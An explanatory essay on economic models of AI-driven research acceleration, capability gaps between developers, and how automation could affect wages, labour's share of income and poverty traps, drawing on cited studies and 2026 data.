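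Cunningham and colleagues model the period before AI does all the research by multiplying r by two other elasticities: how much research effort rises with capability, and how much capability rises with efficiency. Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. One percent more efficiency adds about 0.065 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. If r is 1, acceleration sustains itself when one extra point makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

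Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point actually raises productivity by 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers reported in a 2026 survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated, but that the gain per point has been rising. Their conclusion that the loop is still too weak also depends on r. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year while effort tripled, the threshold would be about 7 percent, and 9 percent would be enough.

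### Several loops together

A research feedback loop that would fade by itself can still accelerate if other loops reinforce it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which discoveries in one field help research in others and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together overcome diminishing returns. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point where the model's output becomes infinite.

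Cunningham and colleagues point out that the same mathematics works for a single company, with its revenue in place of national output. If the company spends its income on compute and the supply of data stays fixed, progress accelerates when

research loop + φ + research-compute loop > 1.

The strength of the research loop is the product of the three elasticities above. φ is the loop elasticity for income spent on training compute, and the last term covers income spent on compute for research. Suppose Harrow's research loop has a strength of 0.4 and its φ is 0.7. Each loop would fade on its own, but their strengths add up to 1.1 even before Harrow buys any chips for research. A developer's growth can therefore accelerate even if its φ is below 1.

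Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50 percent chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, compared with about 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. These figures are judgments, not measurements. Chip factories take years to build, so the chip production loop may be the slowest to start even though it has the highest estimate.

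### Can more researchers replace experiments?

The main objection to a software explosion is that researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and the supply of chips for these experiments can't grow as quickly as the number of automated researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its 2024 research and development compute for the final training of models it released, and the rest for experiments and other training runs.

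How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiment compute. If both are equally important at the start and compute stays fixed, research output rises as follows:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the researchers | Limit with endless researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | none |
| 2 | 30 times | none |

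Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, the two are substitutes, with an elasticity above 1. In another version, which accounts for the growing size of the best models, they are complements. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as a frontier training run, a fixed stock of chips can run fewer experiments as models grow. The data are not sufficient to determine which version is right.

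Eth and Davidson accept that limited compute and months-long training runs would slow progress, but doubt that they would stop it. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips could run more of them. This reply is weaker if the best new methods only work at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute T multiplied by either algorithm quality A or T, whichever is smaller. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further has no effect until the developer gets more chips.

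Some research tasks may also need people for longer than others. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an intelligence explosion if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between AI doing more research per chip and AI taking over tasks that only people could do before. When tasks complement one another, the remaining human tasks limit the gains from more efficient AI. The paper's model omits compute for experiments, so it can't settle the dispute over chips.

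A developer could measure how staff and compute affect research progress by giving teams random amounts of each, though this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### The speed-up inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed outside evidence on how much AI speeds up research. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and held about fifteen interviews with employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurement, on Anthropic's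 own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, and the figure falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main reasons for METR's conclusions.

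Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that individual researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. She reasons that algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must be improving two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If researchers and experiment compute matter equally and their elasticity of substitution is 1, research output rises with the square root of labour, so labour would have to become four to nine times as productive. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she puts the current figure at about 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report informally. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts.

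Evidence from code also suggests a speedup, but gives a lower minimum for its size. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), also of METR, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, this increase implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation is Kwa's own, and some colleagues disagree with it.

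These figures are also relevant to the compute dispute. At an elasticity of 0.5 in the table above, adding researchers could at most double research output, however many were added. If algorithms are improving nearly three times as fast, either researchers can substitute for experiments more easily than an elasticity of 0.5 implies, or Anthropic's experiment compute has also grown faster than before.

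Progress can double in speed without continuing to accelerate. According to Cotra, ideas keep getting harder to find, so AI has to keep adding more to researchers' output just to hold progress at its new speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted that analysis as well. He also notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. One year of faster progress at one company can't show whether the feedback loop is strong enough to keep progress accelerating.

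### Turning a time lag into a capability gap

Faster progress widens the gap between two developers even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. The ratio of their effective compute is 2^(lag ÷ doubling time). For a lag of four months, close to the measured average for open-weight models, this gives:

| Effective compute doubles every | Ratio | Gap on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|
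| 6 months | 1.6 | 3 points |
| 3 months | 2.5 | 6 points |
| 1 month | 16 | 18 points |

The last column uses the slope from Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. Doubling every three months is close to the 14-fold yearly growth that Gundlach and colleagues assume. If effective compute doubled every month, the follower, with the same four-month lag, would be further behind the leader than Claude 3.7 Sonnet was behind Opus 4.8.

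If growth keeps accelerating, the ratio of the leader's software efficiency to the follower's keeps rising. Suppose both developers follow the path for r = 2, with the follower four months behind. The leader's software is 1.4 times as efficient as the follower's at the start, 4 times as efficient four months before the date when the leader's efficiency would become infinite, and 25 times as efficient one month before that date. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a small difference in technical skill could lead to a large gap in power this way.

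The lag could grow or shrink. If the leader sells its model, rivals can use it to speed up their own research. Keeping the model private lengthens the lag. Anthropic said it made its redactions to avoid helping other developers speed up. The effect on the gap depends on how much of the research gain stays inside the company. Methods that everyone learns at once speed up the whole industry without widening the leader's relative lead.

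### When the acceleration ends

No software can become infinitely efficient. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that low-level code already using a chip at 50 percent efficiency can improve by a factor of two at most. AI may also improve only part of the training process. If two steps use equal amounts of compute and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one, the total falls by only about half. Progress may therefore come in a spurt that ends once the remaining steps account for most of the compute.

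Suppose the spurt for r = 2 stops when software is 1,000 times as efficient as at the start. When the leader reaches that ceiling, a follower four months behind has software about one fiftieth as efficient as the leader's. The follower reaches the ceiling four months later, closing the software gap. By then, the leader has had at least a tenfold advantage for a little less than four months.

The leader's chips could still keep it ahead. If Harrow has twice as many chips as Pell, it has twice the effective compute even when their software is equally good. It could also use the months when its software is better to win contracts, earn more and buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that political elites could use a temporary rise in their power to capture institutions, and their control of those institutions might last longer than the technical lead.

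If Harrow came out of the spurt with four times as many chips as Pell, the income loop would determine whether that lead shrank or grew. With starting stocks of 4 and 1 and s = 0.1, the ratio of Harrow's chips to Pell's would fall to about 2.8 after ten years at φ = 0.5 and stay at 4 at φ = 1. At φ = 1.5 it would grow without bound within those ten years. Pell's software would have caught up long before then.

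## What happens to wages when AI capital can replace labour

AI that can do a researcher's job can probably do many other jobs too, so it will affect people who neither build nor own it. Whether they gain depends on how easily capital can replace labour. Capital here means everything used in production other than people's work, such as vans, factories and chips.

A courier firm with ten drivers and ten vans gains little from an eleventh van, because no one is free to drive it. If it bought ten more vans anyway, an extra driver would become very valuable. In the same way, owners who keep investing have usually lowered the return on their own capital and raised wages, which has limited further accumulation. But if vans drive themselves, the eleventh can earn about as much as the tenth, and buying more vans no longer makes drivers scarce.

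### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily capital replaces labour. Suppose wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of capital. If firms respond by using 5 percent more capital per worker, σ is 0.5, and if they use 20 percent more, σ is 2. Economists call capital and labour gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1.

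A common formula for output Y keeps σ constant:

Y = [θK^ρ + (1 − θ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

K is the stock of capital, L is the amount of labour, and θ is the weight on capital. In a competitive market, a unit of capital earns what one more unit would add to output, which is θ(Y/K)^(1−ρ). A unit of labour earns (1 − θ)(Y/L)^(1−ρ). Multiplying the first by K and the second by L gives the total income of each. Dividing one total by the other cancels Y:

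capital income / labour income = θ/(1 − θ) × (K/L)^ρ.

If capital starts with 35 percent of income, the ratio of capital income to labour income is 0.54. If capital per worker then rises 100-fold with no change in technology, the effect on this ratio depends on σ. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, so the ratio falls by a factor of 100 and capital's share drops to about 0.5 percent. At σ = 2, ρ is 0.5, so the ratio rises tenfold and capital's share reaches about 84 percent.

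| σ | Capital's share | Output | Wage | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | down 99.98% |
| 1 | 35% | 5 times | 5 times | down 95% |
| 2 | 84% | 17 times | 4.2 times | down 59% |

Wages rise in every row. At σ = 2, labour's share falls from 65 to 16 percent, yet each worker earns four times as much. With this formula, extra capital alone never lowers wages. Wages can fall only if technology changes so that machines can do tasks that previously required people.

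Capital's share is also the exponent φ in the income loop for the whole economy. This share falls almost to zero at σ = 0.5, so growth through reinvestment soon stops, but it rises towards 1 at σ = 2.

### Piketty on the past and the future

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to keep growing until wars or other shocks interrupt it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. This makes incomes ever more unequal only if capital's share of income does not fall as capital accumulates. Piketty believed σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, had been above 1 for centuries.

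Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. Among countries with equally advanced technology, a smaller share of income also tends to go to capital in those with more capital per worker, as expected if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is below 1.

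Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which also suggests that labour is what holds production back. If a firm had 100 workers and 1,000 robots that did the same job, making the robots 1 percent better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent better, so inventors would concentrate on getting more out of machines.

Piketty's evidence came from Britain and France in the middle of the twentieth century. Both had less capital relative to output than before or since. A σ below 1 predicts that capital's share of income would rise in these conditions, but it dipped. Trammell and Patel reply that both governments regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite a calculation by the economist Matthew Rognlie, in which the anomaly disappears after he excludes housing and adjusts for depreciation and the price of capital goods.

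The forecast doesn't depend on this historical argument, because once machines can do every job, extra machines stay useful without extra workers. Trammell and Patel expect capital's share of income to rise towards 100 percent, which would make people's incomes depend almost entirely on what they own. The claim about the past is based on thousands of estimates, but no economy has ever been fully automated, so the forecast is based on theory.

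### Would labour's share fall to zero?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share but doubts that the share will reach 100 percent. If σ is above 1 but finite, workers still earn something, so their share goes to zero only if capital grows without limit. But savers stop adding capital when its return no longer covers depreciation plus the reward they want for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5 percent a year.

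In the table's σ = 2 case, the return on capital never falls below 35 percent of its starting level. Suppose the return starts at 15 percent a year before depreciation. Its floor is then 5.25 percent. If depreciation is 5 percent and savers want 3 percent after depreciation, accumulation stops when the return reaches 8 percent. By then, capital per worker has grown about 13-fold and capital's share is 66 percent. If better technology doubled the return at every level of capital, the floor would be 10.5 percent, so accumulation would never stop and labour's share would fall toward zero.

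Albrecht expects AI hardware to need a much higher return, because new chips make old ones obsolete. Hardware that loses 30 percent of its value each year has to earn about 33 percent a year to be worth buying, and capital grows without limit only if hardware keeps earning that much however much of it there is. Falling prices weaken this objection. Chips become obsolete largely because newer ones do the same work for less money. If the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30 percent a year, so does the income that investors need from it. Obsolescence therefore raises the required income at first, but falling prices keep lowering it afterwards. Shortages of land or energy could stop accumulation more reliably.

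### When people are the bottleneck

Automation can raise wages as long as people still have to do some of the work. If AI makes every part of building a house cheap except the plumbing, customers will want more houses, and each one will need a plumber. Trammell and Patel accept that labour's share of income could rise in such an economy.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show how far this effect can go. In their model, machines can do every task below some level of complexity, and only people can do the rest. One of their examples has ten units of capital for each worker, and a unit of capital does as much of an automated task as a worker would. The tasks are strong complements, with an elasticity of 0.2 between them. Their formulas give:

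| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first, people concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do, and their work becomes more valuable because everything else is plentiful. Wages rise almost sevenfold, peaking when machines can do about 82 percent of tasks. Wages then fall because too many people are competing for the remaining tasks. At 91 percent, some people have to do the same work as machines, a worker earns only as much as one unit of capital, and the entire wage gain has been lost. A long period of rising wages is therefore weak evidence that wages will keep rising.

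Investment can postpone the fall in wages. In this model, labour stays scarce as long as capital per worker exceeds the ratio of tasks that machines can do to tasks they can't. That threshold is 19 units of capital per worker when machines can do 95 percent of tasks, and 99 units when they can do 99 percent.

Korinek and Suh model wages as depending on whether investment keeps up with automation, and they simulate four scenarios. In the first, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages both rise forever at about the pace of the past century. In the second and third, machines can do every task within 20 years and within five, respectively. Output grows roughly ten times as fast, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In the fourth, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones, and wages collapse, then recover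 once investment has caught up.

These simulations treat all workers as alike. When Korinek and Suh let skills differ, automation can leave a shrinking group of superstars with ever-higher pay while most workers lose. A society could reserve some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people. If it reserved enough of them, labour would stay scarce and wages would keep growing even after machines could do everything.

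### Wages after AGI

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies an economy in which AI can do all work and the supply of compute keeps growing. Some work, which may include producing energy, is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy can't keep growing unless the amount of that work also grows or its price rises without limit. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, is supplementary, meaning that the economy can grow without more of it. AI eventually takes over all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could not keep up with a growing economy. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only where their wages are lower than the cost of automating it.

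Output in this economy depends on the sum of compute and human work, with human work measured by the compute needed to replace it. A person's pay therefore depends on how much compute their work saves. Suppose the compute needed to do an accountant's most demanding task could otherwise produce $40,000 worth of goods a year. The accountant can then earn $40,000 a year, however rich the rest of the economy becomes.

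Albrecht writes that labour becomes worthless if machines are perfect substitutes for it. In Restrepo's model they are perfect substitutes, but wages stay positive because compute is scarce. Labour's share of income approaches zero because income from compute keeps growing while wages don't.

How long this would take depends on the amount of compute. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 calculations a second for a human brain and about 10^21 for all the world's computers. At the lower brain estimate, five billion workers would perform 50,000 times as many calculations as the computers, so they could still earn nearly all income even if AGI already existed. If compute tripled every year, as the world's AI compute did in 2025, the computers would match the workers' total in about ten years. Labour's share would then be at most one half, and after ten more years it would be at most 0.002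 percent. The higher brain estimate would delay both dates by about four years. These dates assume that AI needs as much computation as a brain to do the same work, and that chip production can keep up.

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before it. Some of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so the wider economy has to offer them at least that much. However, the "before" in this comparison is an economy with no compute at all. In the table from Korinek and Suh's model, wages after full automation equal those before any automation but are 85 percent below their peak. Today's wages already reflect much automation, so they could fall a long way without contradicting Restrepo's result. The people in the zone would also need land and energy, and might have to outbid AI companies for them.

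In Restrepo's model, wages also depend on the path to AGI. If compute is the limiting factor, total wages rise smoothly. If compute is plentiful and new algorithms are the limiting factor, a breakthrough can automate the last task that a group of workers had to itself, and their pay drops at once.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers whether physical work could protect wages for longer. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines often need far more computation for things people find easy, such as walking or gripping, than for logic and arithmetic. If automating essential physical tasks takes enough compute, people keep doing those tasks for a long time, and labour keeps a positive share of a growing economy. But people keep the tasks permanently only if compute stops growing or no amount of it can automate them.

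### When AI helps to build AI

The effect on wages can also differ greatly between occupations. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models three groups of workers. AI can replace the first group, such as customer service staff. The second, such as machine learning engineers, help to build AI and also have useful jobs elsewhere. The third, such as nurses, neither help to build AI nor can be replaced by it.

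As long as firms use both AI and replaceable workers for the same job, those workers' wage equals the price of AI, so it falls as AI becomes cheaper to produce. The builders' wage rises, because AI companies and other firms compete to hire them. In an example where builders and replaceable workers are equally important in making AI, the ratio of the builders' wage to the replaceable workers' wage is

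A²/4,

where A is the productivity of the AI industry. Firms start using AI when A reaches 2, at which point both groups earn the same.

When people do all the work of building AI, this ratio reaches a plateau. Replaceable workers move into the AI industry, where they do jobs such as testing models. By the time A is about 3.5, all of them have moved, and the ratio stays at 3 from then on. If AI can replace them in the AI industry as well, there is no plateau. The ratio reaches 9 when A is 6 and 100 when A is 20. Solving the model for A = 6 gives these wages, where each group earned 100 before AI:

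| | Only people build AI | AI helps to build AI |
|---|---|---|
| Replaceable workers | 66 | 28 |
| Builders of AI | 198 | 253 |
| Other workers | 132 | 141 |

The wages of "other workers" rise exactly in line with total output, so using AI to build AI makes the economy richer. But replaceable workers lose 72 percent of their pay instead of 34 percent. Anyone who retrains as a builder gets the higher wage, but retraining doesn't narrow the wage ratio while firms still use both, because the size of each group doesn't appear in the formula.

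The model probably overstates how well the builders would do, since it assumes that AI never replaces them. AI developers are trying to automate the builders' work too. If the developers succeed, the builders would lose their premium, and the income would go to the owners of whatever was still scarce. Jackson and Kanik note that the same reasoning applies to inputs such as computing infrastructure, energy and land.

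### American workers' share of income in 2026

American employees received 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in wages and benefits in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This puts 2026 on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which their share is below half.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) publishes a different figure, the share of business output paid to workers as compensation. It was 52.8 percent in the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows that it was 66.2 percent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, so at least two thirds of the fall happened before anyone used modern language models at work. Federal Reserve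 official Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

The labour share has been falling faster recently. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 1.6 percent (almost one percentage point) lower than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series. The average decline since 1960 is about 0.3 percent a year. A faster decline in one year could still be an ordinary fluctuation.

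Workers have received little of the recent growth in productivity. Output per hour rose by 2.2 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity up 2.2 percent from second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026* (2026), while hourly compensation, adjusted for consumer prices, fell by 0.1 percent. The bureau's November release put productivity growth in the year to the third quarter at 2.1 percent.

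AI is only one possible cause of the long decline in workers' share of economic output. GDN Online attributes the decline partly to weaker unions and globalisation. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) reports that economists disagree about how much is due to weaker bargaining power, to automation and to changes in how businesses record income. For example, a lawyer who becomes a partner may take a share of the profits instead of a salary while doing much the same work. Higher markups can also shift income from workers to owners, and Firooz and colleagues found that markups rose more in industries that adopted AI faster.

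The decline in labour's share doesn't show that σ has risen above 1. If σ is below 1, as most estimates suggest, investment alone should have raised the share, so something else must have outweighed it. That could be automation, but it could equally be weaker unions or less competition.

Gross domestic income includes the money firms need to replace worn-out equipment. Suppose a company earns $100 million, pays its workers $50 million and spends $15 million replacing old chips. Labour gets 50 percent of the gross income but 59 percent of what is left after replacing the chips. If companies use more equipment that wears out quickly, labour's share of gross income can fall without owners becoming richer.

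Labour's share of income combines the pay of chief executives and cleaners, so it can't show which workers are losing. It also doesn't show who receives the rest. Many workers own shares through their pensions, but Trammell and Patel report that 42 percent of Americans owned no stock at all in 2022.

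## Poverty traps for people who own little capital

A household whose wages fall can still do well if it owns enough capital to make up the difference. Suppose it has wealth k, earns a return r on that wealth, receives a wage w each year and has to spend c on necessities. Its wealth then changes at the rate

dk/dt = rk + w − c.

As long as w is above c, even a household with no wealth can save. If w falls below c, perhaps because machines do the same work for less, the household has to cover the shortfall from its capital. Its wealth holds steady only at

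k* = (c − w)/r.

With a wage of $10,000, necessary spending of $20,000 and a return of 5 percent, k* is $200,000. A household with $100,000 of capital earns $5,000 on it in the first year, so it has to sell some and earns less the next year. After about 14 years it has nothing left. A household that started with $300,000 has about $400,000 by then.

In the earlier equation for compute, such a threshold appeared only when φ was above 1. Here every dollar earns the same return, whoever owns it, and the threshold comes from the fixed cost of necessities. That cost takes a much larger share of a small owner's return. A household with $300,000 can reinvest $5,000 a year, while one with $600,000 can reinvest $20,000. Doubling wealth quadruples new investment in this example, but the multiple is smaller for larger fortunes.

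### Faster growth helps only those with savings

If AI raised the return on capital to 20 percent, the threshold would fall from $200,000 to $50,000. The full solution, with k₀ as starting wealth, is k* + (k₀ − k*)e^(rt). It gives these results after ten years:

| Starting wealth | Return of 5% | Return of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | nothing | nothing |
| $30,000 | gone after 3.3 years | gone after 4.6 years |
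| $100,000 | $35,000 | $419,000 |
| $300,000 | $365,000 | $1.9 million |

The higher return keeps the household with $100,000 from running out of savings, but it makes the $30,000 household's savings last only about 16 months longer. A household with no savings gains nothing and is still $10,000 short every year. A household in debt is worse off if its interest rate rises too. Faster growth can help these households only by raising wages, lowering prices or paying for transfers.

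*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) finds a similar split in a model of a whole economy. When automation raises productivity, total consumption rises, but households with low skills and little wealth consume less than they would have without automation, because they own too little to make up for their lost wages.

### Borrowing limits and minimum investments

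Long before modern AI, economists studied how starting wealth can decide a family's future. In *Income Distribution and Macroeconomics*, Galor and Zeira (1993) model people who have the same abilities but inherit different amounts from their parents. Young people can pay a fixed cost to study and become skilled workers, or they can start unskilled work at once. Those who borrow to study pay a higher interest rate than savers receive, because lenders spend money keeping track of borrowers.

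Suppose studying costs 100. A skilled worker earns 360 in the second half of life, and an unskilled worker earns 20 in each half. Savings double between the two halves, but debts quadruple. Parents leave 30 percent of their final wealth to their only child. In Galor and Zeira's formulas, anyone who inherits more than 50 chooses to study, but a family stays skilled forever only if it starts above 60. A child who inherits 55 borrows to study, repays the loan and leaves 54. The inheritance keeps shrinking until a great-great-grandchild gets less than 50 and doesn't study, and it eventually settles at 45. A child who inherits 65 leaves 66, and that family's inheritances grow toward 120.

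The trap arises only if schooling has a fixed cost and borrowers pay more interest than savers receive. If people could buy schooling in small amounts, or borrow at the rate savers receive, all families would end up with the same wealth.

*Occupational Choice and the Process of Development* (Banerjee and Newman, 1993) applies the same idea to starting a business. Poor people can't borrow enough to start one, so they work for wealthier people who can. *A simple model of inequality, occupational choice, and development* (Ghatak and Jiang, 2002) simplifies the model and shows that a poor family's prospects also depend on how many other people are poor. Suppose a business needs an owner and one worker, and produces 30 after the cost of its capital. Either person could earn 10 alone. If more than half the population is too poor to start a business, there are more workers than jobs, so the wage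 stays at 10 and the owner keeps 20. If fewer than half are too poor, owners compete for workers until both earn 15. An owner who could use AI instead of a worker would have no reason to compete for workers.

### When skill no longer pays

If AI can do skilled work, the skilled wage may fall until studying is no longer worth its cost, which in the example happens below 260. Galor and Zeira's 1988 working paper treats this case as temporary. If nobody studied, there would be no demand for capital, so interest rates would fall until studying was worthwhile again. But in their model, capital is useful only together with skilled workers. AI capital that works without them could keep earning a high return.

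The minimum investment would then be k*, the amount of capital that covers the gap between wages and necessities. Anyone can put a few dollars into a stock fund, so the fixed cost and the expensive loans no longer matter. The difficulty is keeping the investment while bills exceed wages.

High returns would also let families escape the older kind of trap, but not this one, because a family whose wage doesn't cover its necessities has nothing to pass on. Galor and Zeira assume that returns are low enough for inheritances to level off. In the example, even unskilled families always pass on 30 percent of what they have, so they would get richer without limit if savings grew more than about 3.3-fold between the two halves of life.

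Automation may also raise the amount of capital an economy needs to escape a poverty trap. In the model of *Wariness and Poverty Traps* (2025), this threshold is higher when machines produce a larger fraction of the economy's goods. Making capital a better substitute for labour can raise or lower the threshold, depending on the model's other parameters.

### Field evidence

The best evidence that such thresholds exist comes from rural Bangladesh. *Why Do People Stay Poor?* (Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues, 2022) follows 6,000 very poor households over 11 years. In 2007, the development organisation BRAC gave a random half of them training and assets worth about 9,045 taka ($490, adjusted for local prices). Almost all the women who received the assets chose a cow.

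Households with assets worth more than about 9,309 taka ($504), including the cow, tended to accumulate more, while those with less tended to lose what they had. The cow alone was worth slightly less than this threshold, so a household also needed a few hundred taka's worth of its own equipment, roughly enough to cover part of the cost of a cart for reaching the market. The gap between the two groups was wider after 11 years than after four.

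BRAC assigned cows at random, but not the assets households already had, so households with slightly more might have been more capable. Balboni and colleagues checked this in villages that had not yet received cows. Households there with slightly more assets were more likely to lose them, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were more capable. The threshold also remained after the researchers accounted for education and other measured skills.

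Other studies disagree about whether poverty traps are common. Balboni and colleagues list four studies that followed incomes or assets over time and found no threshold, including one by Jalan and Ravallion and one by Arunachalam and Shenoy. Other studies found thresholds in South Africa, in remote parts of Kenya and Madagascar, and among Ethiopian cattle herders. A 2014 review by Kraay and McKenzie found no conclusive evidence for the assumptions behind many of the models. Thresholds are hard to detect without an experiment because households move away from them, so few remain nearby to observe.

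The Bangladeshi trap also worked differently from the one AI might create. The women were poor because they couldn't afford the assets that would have made their work more productive. Balboni and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the households would have specialized in raising livestock if they had been as wealthy as their better-off neighbours. An AI trap would affect people whose work had lost its value, and they would need enough capital to live on instead of wages. The study is good evidence that a small difference in starting wealth can have lasting effects, but it can't show how high the threshold would be in an automated economy.

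### Who would start below the line

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to Trammell and Patel. Many others own some wealth but hardly any shares. In 2023, the richest 1 percent of American households held 54 percent of the public stock that households owned, the next 9 percent held 39 percent, and the poorer half held 1 percent. If AI raised the dividends on all these shares equally, the poorer half would get $1 of every extra $100.

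The newest American figures come from the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026). *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (Beren, 2026) reports that the share of families owning individual stocks directly fell to 19.0 percent in 2025, while the typical holding among those families rose by 83 percent to $30,000. More families own stocks through funds and retirement accounts. A holding of $30,000 earns $1,500 a year at 5 percent, far less than the $10,000 shortfall in the example.

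Young people would be especially exposed, because they have had little time to save and may have decades of low wages ahead. The same survey found that families headed by someone aged 75 or older are now the wealthiest, while the youngest families lost wealth between 2022 and 2025 (ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026)). Many young adults can rely on relatives, but this help is worth most to those whose parents own capital. In another survey, the Federal Reserve found that 49 percent of adults under 30 lived with a parent in 2025, and 47 percent had received outside help with an expense in the past year.

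The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel argue that a cheap house would gain little value from automation, because it can't be used to make computers, robots or energy. Most of its price reflects the building and the people living nearby, and land itself can be very cheap. The price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

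A house does protect its owner from having to pay rent. If that saves the household in the example $8,000 a year, its necessary spending falls to $12,000 and its threshold from $200,000 to $40,000. Selling the house for $150,000 and buying shares would bring in $7,500 a year at a 5 percent return, less than the rent the household would have to pay. At 20 percent, the shares would bring in $30,000. A homeowner could therefore gain from high returns by selling, but only before the price of the house fell.

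### What could prevent a trap

The threshold disappears if necessities become cheap enough. If AI and robots halved the cost of everything in the household's $20,000 budget, its $10,000 wage would cover the bill. But prices are unlikely to fall evenly. If half the budget went to rent, and rent rose by half while everything else became 80 percent cheaper, the household would still need $17,000 a year, and its threshold at a 5 percent return would be $140,000. If ordinary houses lose value, as Trammell and Patel expect, that would hurt their owners but could lower rents.

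Wages might also stay high enough to prevent a poverty trap. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect labour to keep a stable share of income in the long run if some essential tasks still need people. Even if labour's share fell close to zero, a trap would not necessarily follow, because the threshold depends on what a wage can buy.

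A government could also make up the shortfall. A yearly payment of $10,000 would lower the threshold in the example to zero, and a household could save anything it earned on top of the payment. Growiec and colleagues warn that a fixed payment would soon become insignificant in a fast-growing economy, and suggest linking it to total output or capital. The government would still need a way to pay for it. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026), a state that promises everyone an income but taxes too little ends up with explosively growing debt.

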